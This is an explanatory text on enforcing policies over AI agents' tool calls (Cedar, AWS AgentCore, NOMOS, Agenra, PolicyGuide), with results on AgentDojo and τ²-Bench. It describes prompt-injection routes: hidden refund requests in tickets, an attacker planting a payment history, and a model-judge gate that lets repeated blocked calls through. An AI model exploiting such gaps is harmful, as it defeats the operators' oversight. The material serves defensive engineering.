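| Allow refunds up to $200 on this customer's orders today | Any within that limit |
| Allow all refunds | Any that R1 permits |

The middle option is sensible if a customer has returned several items. But if the customer's next ticket contains a hidden request for $180 on order 1001, the assistant can pay it without asking Dana. The boundary limits which refunds are possible, but it can allow both a refund Dana wanted and one that only the ticket requested. Dana should approve refunds individually when the retailer can't easily recover the money, even if she has to click more often.

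## Writing policies and checking what they say

A policy engine applies the rule as written, even if the retailer meant something else. If a programmer leaves the 90-day limit out of R1, the engine will allow a refund on order 1004, the 120-day-old West order, and that decision will be correct under the policy. Testing the engine won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the policy with what the retailer wanted.

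### From a handbook to a formal rule

Most businesses write their rules in English. Suppose the retailer's staff handbook has a longer version of R1:

> Clerks may refund recent orders from their own region, up to $500. Final-sale items are not refundable unless they arrived damaged. Clerks should be careful with customers who claim often.

Somebody has to interpret almost every phrase to turn this into Cedar. "Recent" needs a number of days. "Up to $500" could apply to each refund or to all refunds on an order. No policy can enforce the second sentence unless the order records have a field that marks final-sale items. The exception for damage could depend on the customer's word or on an inspection. The last sentence is advice, which the engine can't apply until the retailer chooses a threshold, such as three claims in a month.

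A language model can do the translation, but it may skip these decisions or make them without reporting them. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition, so they check the result for each kind of error.

Tool calls also lack much of the information that written rules depend on. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the requirements in τ²-Bench's customer-service policies by what a checker needs to verify them. The call's arguments were enough for 14 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy and none of the 28 in the retail policy. For example, a retail agent may cancel only pending orders, but an order's status is in the retailer's records, not in the call. Some requirements, such as a ban on subjective recommendations, don't concern tool calls.

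### Amazon's drafting loop

AWS lets administrators draft AgentCore policies by describing in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. A language model turns the description into Cedar policies, which Cedar checks against AgentCore's schema to rule out unknown tools and arguments. A program called Cedar Analysis then turns each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The model uses the errors found by Cedar Analysis to correct the policies.

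When someone attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set. If it finds a conflict or another logical error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop that also uses the agent's system prompt and existing policy documents. AWS says its loop significantly improves the accuracy of generated policies, but gives no figures.

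Three of AWS's examples show what the analysis can find. In the first, a policy permits a refund if the customer's tier meets both of these conditions:

```
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold" &&
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum"
```

The policy requires the tier to be both Gold and Platinum, but its author meant "or". A solver finds the mistake by treating the tier as an unknown, t, and looking for a value that satisfies t = Gold ∧ t = Platinum. No value does, so the policy can't permit anything. Customers will report the resulting refusals. The same mistake in a forbid policy would be more dangerous, because the prohibition would never apply and nobody would get an error.

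The second example involves two policies. One permits Gold customers to process refunds under $100, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Because forbid policies override permit policies in Cedar, a Gold customer's refund of amount a needs:

a < 100 ∧ ¬(a < 500)

No amount is both below $100 and at least $500, so the permit policy has no effect. Whoever wrote the forbid policy may have meant refunds *above* $500, but the solver can't determine which policy is wrong.

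In the third example, a policy permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except orders that include limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 items. Adding a condition looks like a restriction, but this one narrows the exception, so the policy permits more than before. If q is the quantity and L means that the order includes limited-edition products, the two versions are:

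old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The solver looks for an order that the new version allows and the old one doesn't. Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items qualifies, and AWS gives the example of 73 items. The solver finds no order that the old version allows and the new one doesn't, so Cedar Analysis reports that the new policy is "more permissive".

The solver works out what the conditions imply until it reaches a contradiction or finds values that satisfy them all, rather than trying quantities one at a time. When it reports that no such order exists, it has therefore ruled out every quantity.

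However, the solver can't determine whether an order of 73 limited-edition items *should* get a discount. It also wouldn't detect that R1 had lost its 90-day limit, because the shorter policy uses real fields, allows some refunds, refuses others and conflicts with nothing. AWS writes that organizations need mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended. The analysis provides useful certainty about what the policies allow, but what the organization intended isn't one of its inputs. The retailer could state separately that no refund may go to an order more than 90 days old, and have a solver look for an allowed refund that violates this, but somebody would still have to remember the requirement.

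### Rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when software enforces rules that a language model has extracted from a written policy. Their compiler, NOMOS, works in four stages:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition, such as "the order is not pending", and to the tools that the condition should restrict.
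3. Ordinary code checks the resulting rules, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. It writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions that people program in advance, with 34 for the three domains of τ²-Bench. When the model could write conditions freely, it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the case that the policy allowed. NOMOS runs the second stage five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of runs.

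Each rule is either a *prohibition*, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a *precondition*, which blocks a call until its condition holds. If the fact a rule depends on is missing, a prohibition lets the call through but a precondition keeps it blocked, so NOMOS favors preconditions for approvals. This is also a reason to put R1's limits in a Cedar permit policy.

The third stage found several kinds of rule that refer to real tools but can't work properly.

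| Fault | Example | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Customers must authenticate before any action, including the lookups that authenticate them | Exempts those lookups |
| A rule covers too many tools | The user must confirm before the agent checks a flight's status | Limits the rule to tools that change data |
| A tool lacks the argument that the condition reads | An insurance condition applies to a tool for changing flights | Drops the tool from the rule |
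| No tool can satisfy the condition | The airline agent must authenticate users but has no tool for it | Rejects the rule |

The model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline policy, which were reduced to ten, and 53 for the retail policy, which were reduced to five. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates across the five runs, but 29 airline candidates and seven retail ones had structural faults. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules, eight of which couldn't function, and five retail rules, three of which couldn't. One of the retail rules would have blocked every conversation at the start.

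These checks need only the rules, the tool schemas and two small tables about the conditions, and don't require a solver. But they miss some deadlocks. If each of two rules blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, both rules pass the checks.

### Which facts NOMOS accepts, and its results

NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's statement that the user has approved a payment doesn't count. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. If a booking fails, the agent has to ask the user again before retrying, because the second call may differ from the one the user approved.

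A policy can still allow the wrong call if it relies on tool results that an attacker can influence. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker could send the user a small unsolicited payment, which would add the attacker to that history and make them an allowed recipient. Yu and colleagues point out this weakness, but the benchmark attacks couldn't create new records, so the tests didn't measure it.

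The researchers tested NOMOS on τ²-Bench with Gemma 4 26B, an open model.

| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that violated the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that violated the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in tasks completed could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed several times in a row. It also made 116 changes instead of 353.

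The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. It requires the user's confirmation before any action that changes the database, but doesn't specify whether a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together. If it can, the airline agent's rate without NOMOS falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, and NOMOS still reduces it to 2.6%.

On AgentDojo, the cost in utility varied widely between the benchmark's four areas.

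| Area | Attack success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule lets an agent act only on recipients, links and files that the user named. That suits bookings, where the user usually names the hotel. In Slack, users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link the user never typed.

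AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote them, and they revised the banking policy after the first version blocked ordinary tasks. The count of zero successful attacks for banking also omits some harm. In eight of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment because of the injected text, but to someone already in the history. The rules allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. The compiler is proprietary, so other researchers can inspect the finished rules but can't generate their own.

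### What Agenra proves

Mathematical proof gives the strongest guarantees for a policy. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose rules cover the data a call uses, the addresses an agent discovers while working, and the number of times it may act. The core of its monitor is written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. The proofs apply to the same functions that check live calls.

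In the researchers' main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. Two lines of the policy restrict where the address and the text come from:

```
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }
```

The first line takes Alice's address from a designated directory lookup, so an address in some other document can't replace it. The second requires the email body to come from `Sanitize`, a tool that keeps only the public fields. The user's permissions and the application's separate list of limits must both allow the call. The monitor counts each attempt before the tool runs, and a failed attempt still uses up the permission.

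Each proof depends on something that the application has to supply correctly.

| What Lean proves | What the application must get right |
|---|---|
| Every effect declared for an allowed call is within both permission lists | Each tool has only the effects it declares |
| The body came from `Sanitize` | `Sanitize` really removes the private fields |
| The address came from the designated lookup | The directory lists Alice's real address |
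| Each approval covers one exact call and works once | The reviewer was right to approve it |

The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time. They don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools.

Mistakes in the right-hand column can make the monitor allow calls it should block. In one experiment, the researchers declared fewer effects for a batch tool than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Their first policy for the report also lacked the `origin` line. When they replayed calls from earlier agent trials, that policy allowed five emails whose text hadn't come from `Sanitize`. Adding the line blocked all five without blocking any legitimate way to complete the task.

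Under the corrected policy, an agent can still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's document instead of the report, and the result passes because it came from the right tool. The researchers closed this gap by adding a rule about the tool's input. The proofs remained valid throughout because they establish only that the monitor follows the policy, not that the policy is complete.

### A model as the judge

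PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, takes a different approach to conditions that are hard to formalize. It turns a written policy into a workflow graph whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Before the agent answers each user message, a separate language model reads the conversation and determines the next step. This model must confirm eligibility from a tool result, but it can take consent from the user's messages. Tools that change data need the separate model's authorization, which it should give only once the earlier steps are complete.

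This can work for conditions that NOMOS cannot express, such as whether a customer understood and accepted a price. It also suits policies that prescribe an order of steps. In τ²-Bench's telecom policy, 27 of 50 requirements depend on order, compared with one of 28 in retail. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61% in telecom, but only from 60% to 61% in retail.

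However, PolicyGuide's gate is much weaker than a policy engine's. After each user message, it blocks the first unauthorized change and sends the agent corrective guidance, but it lets later unauthorized changes through until the next user message. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing the agent to repeat blocked changes, and every repeated call went through, including all 130 in the longest test. Calls also went through when the judging model failed with an error. Kang and colleagues describe the gate as advisory and suggest stricter versions for applications that need them.

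Using a model as the judge is also slower and more expensive. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to a conversation and makes it take more than five times as long, while NOMOS decides in about three millionths of a second. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a checker modeled on PolicyGuard, an earlier system by Kang and colleagues in which a model reads the whole dialogue before each change. Task success didn't differ significantly, but the simulations took 74% longer with the model-based checker.

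For refunds, the retailer could use a model to guide the assistant through the steps and have the policy engine enforce R1. If the model wrongly concluded that a customer had returned a kettle, R1 would still limit the payment.

### Testing a policy

A policy can pass every static check and still block the wrong calls. NOMOS's telecom policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. The static checks didn't reject the compiled rule because it referred to a real condition and a real tool.

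Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying conversations that the unprotected agent had completed successfully and counting how many calls each rule would have refused. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also restricted a tool for restoring suspended phone lines, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The researchers could therefore remove the faulty half of the rule and keep the rest.

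The retailer could replay a few months of clerks' refunds in the same way. If a draft of R1 refused most of them, the draft would probably be wrong. But some of the logged refunds may have broken the rules, and logs contain only what people did, so they won't include an attack that nobody has tried. One of NOMOS's airline rules got no verdict for one tool because none of the successful runs had used that tool.

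A solver's counterexamples cover requests that don't appear in any log. They also help people who don't read Cedar. A manager may not notice an error in a nested `unless` clause, but can easily say whether an order of 73 limited-edition items should get a discount.

The third kind of test is a set of cases with known answers. Someone who has read the handbook but not the Cedar code should write them, since the programmer would probably repeat any misunderstanding in the code. A few cases for R1 would catch mistakes described earlier.

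| Refund | Right answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| $500 on order 1002 (West, ten days old) | allow | The policy tests for less than $500 |
| $501 on order 1002 | deny | The limit is missing or too high |
| $100 on a West order 91 days old | deny | The age limit is missing |
| $90 on order 1003 (East), with "West" in the call | deny | The policy uses the model's region |
| $100 on a West order with no date | deny | The age limit is in a forbid policy that fails |

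The test set needs refunds that the policy should allow as well as ones it should deny, because a policy that refused everything would pass every test where denial is correct.

Independent tests can also be wrong. To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 calls against the same clauses. Claude's verdicts matched the handwritten rules' results only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the policy, and 30 were Claude's factual mistakes. Three were violations that the handwritten rules had missed. After the researchers corrected those rules, NOMOS's measured violation rate in retail rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

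The comparison did not reveal one mistake because both sets of rules contained it. The airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked these cabin changes, and the handwritten rule counted them as violations. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked individual refusals against the full policy. When two readings conflict, the airline has to decide which it meant, and should then correct the English text as well as the code.

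### When tools or rules change

A policy that was right when the retailer wrote it can stop working when a tool changes. NOMOS had a rule that read an argument named `recipient`, but in some email tools the argument is named `recipients`, so the rule found nothing to check and never blocked a call. In AgentDojo's workspace tests, five of the six links between rules and tools had this kind of fault, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, about as often as with no rules. Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the arguments a rule reads with those a tool accepts. No attack succeeded against a newly compiled set of rules that passed this check.

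Cedar's schema validation would catch a renamed argument too, if the retailer reruns it after each change, but it can't catch a change in what an argument means. If `issue_refund` switched from cents to dollars, a limit of 50,000 would go from $500 to $50,000, and validation would still pass because the field would still be a whole number. So the retailer should rerun its test cases whenever a tool changes, even if the schema stays the same.

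If the retailer adds a new tool such as `issue_store_credit`, Cedar will deny calls to it until a policy permits them. NOMOS blocks a call only when a rule covers it, so the new tool would run unchecked until someone recompiled the policy.

When the rule itself changes, a solver can compare the two versions. If the retailer lowers R1's limit to $400, the new policy should refuse refunds from $401 to $500, and any refund that it allows but the old one refused would reveal a mistake in the edit.

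This comparison isn't enough for permissions that run out. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files, which works the same way for refunds. Suppose the assistant has two permissions, in this order:

1. One refund on order 1002.
2. One refund on order 1001.

For each call, the monitor uses the first permission that fits and hasn't run out, so widening a permission can block a legitimate call. In one example, the first permission allows one refund on order 1002 and the second allows one on order 1001. The assistant can refund order 1001 and then order 1002. If someone widens the first permission to cover either order, the refund on order 1001 uses it up, and the refund on order 1002 fails because the remaining permission covers only order 1001. The change also lets the assistant refund order 1001 twice, which nobody wanted.

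Agenra can check for the first of these problems by trying to prove that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed is still possible under the new one. The researchers wrote 51 test revisions, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised the app's free quota from five messages to ten.

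A certified revision can still be unsafe. When the researchers raised the limit on sending Alice's report from one to two, Agenra certified the change because everything that had worked before still worked. A separate search for forbidden results then found that the agent could send the report twice.
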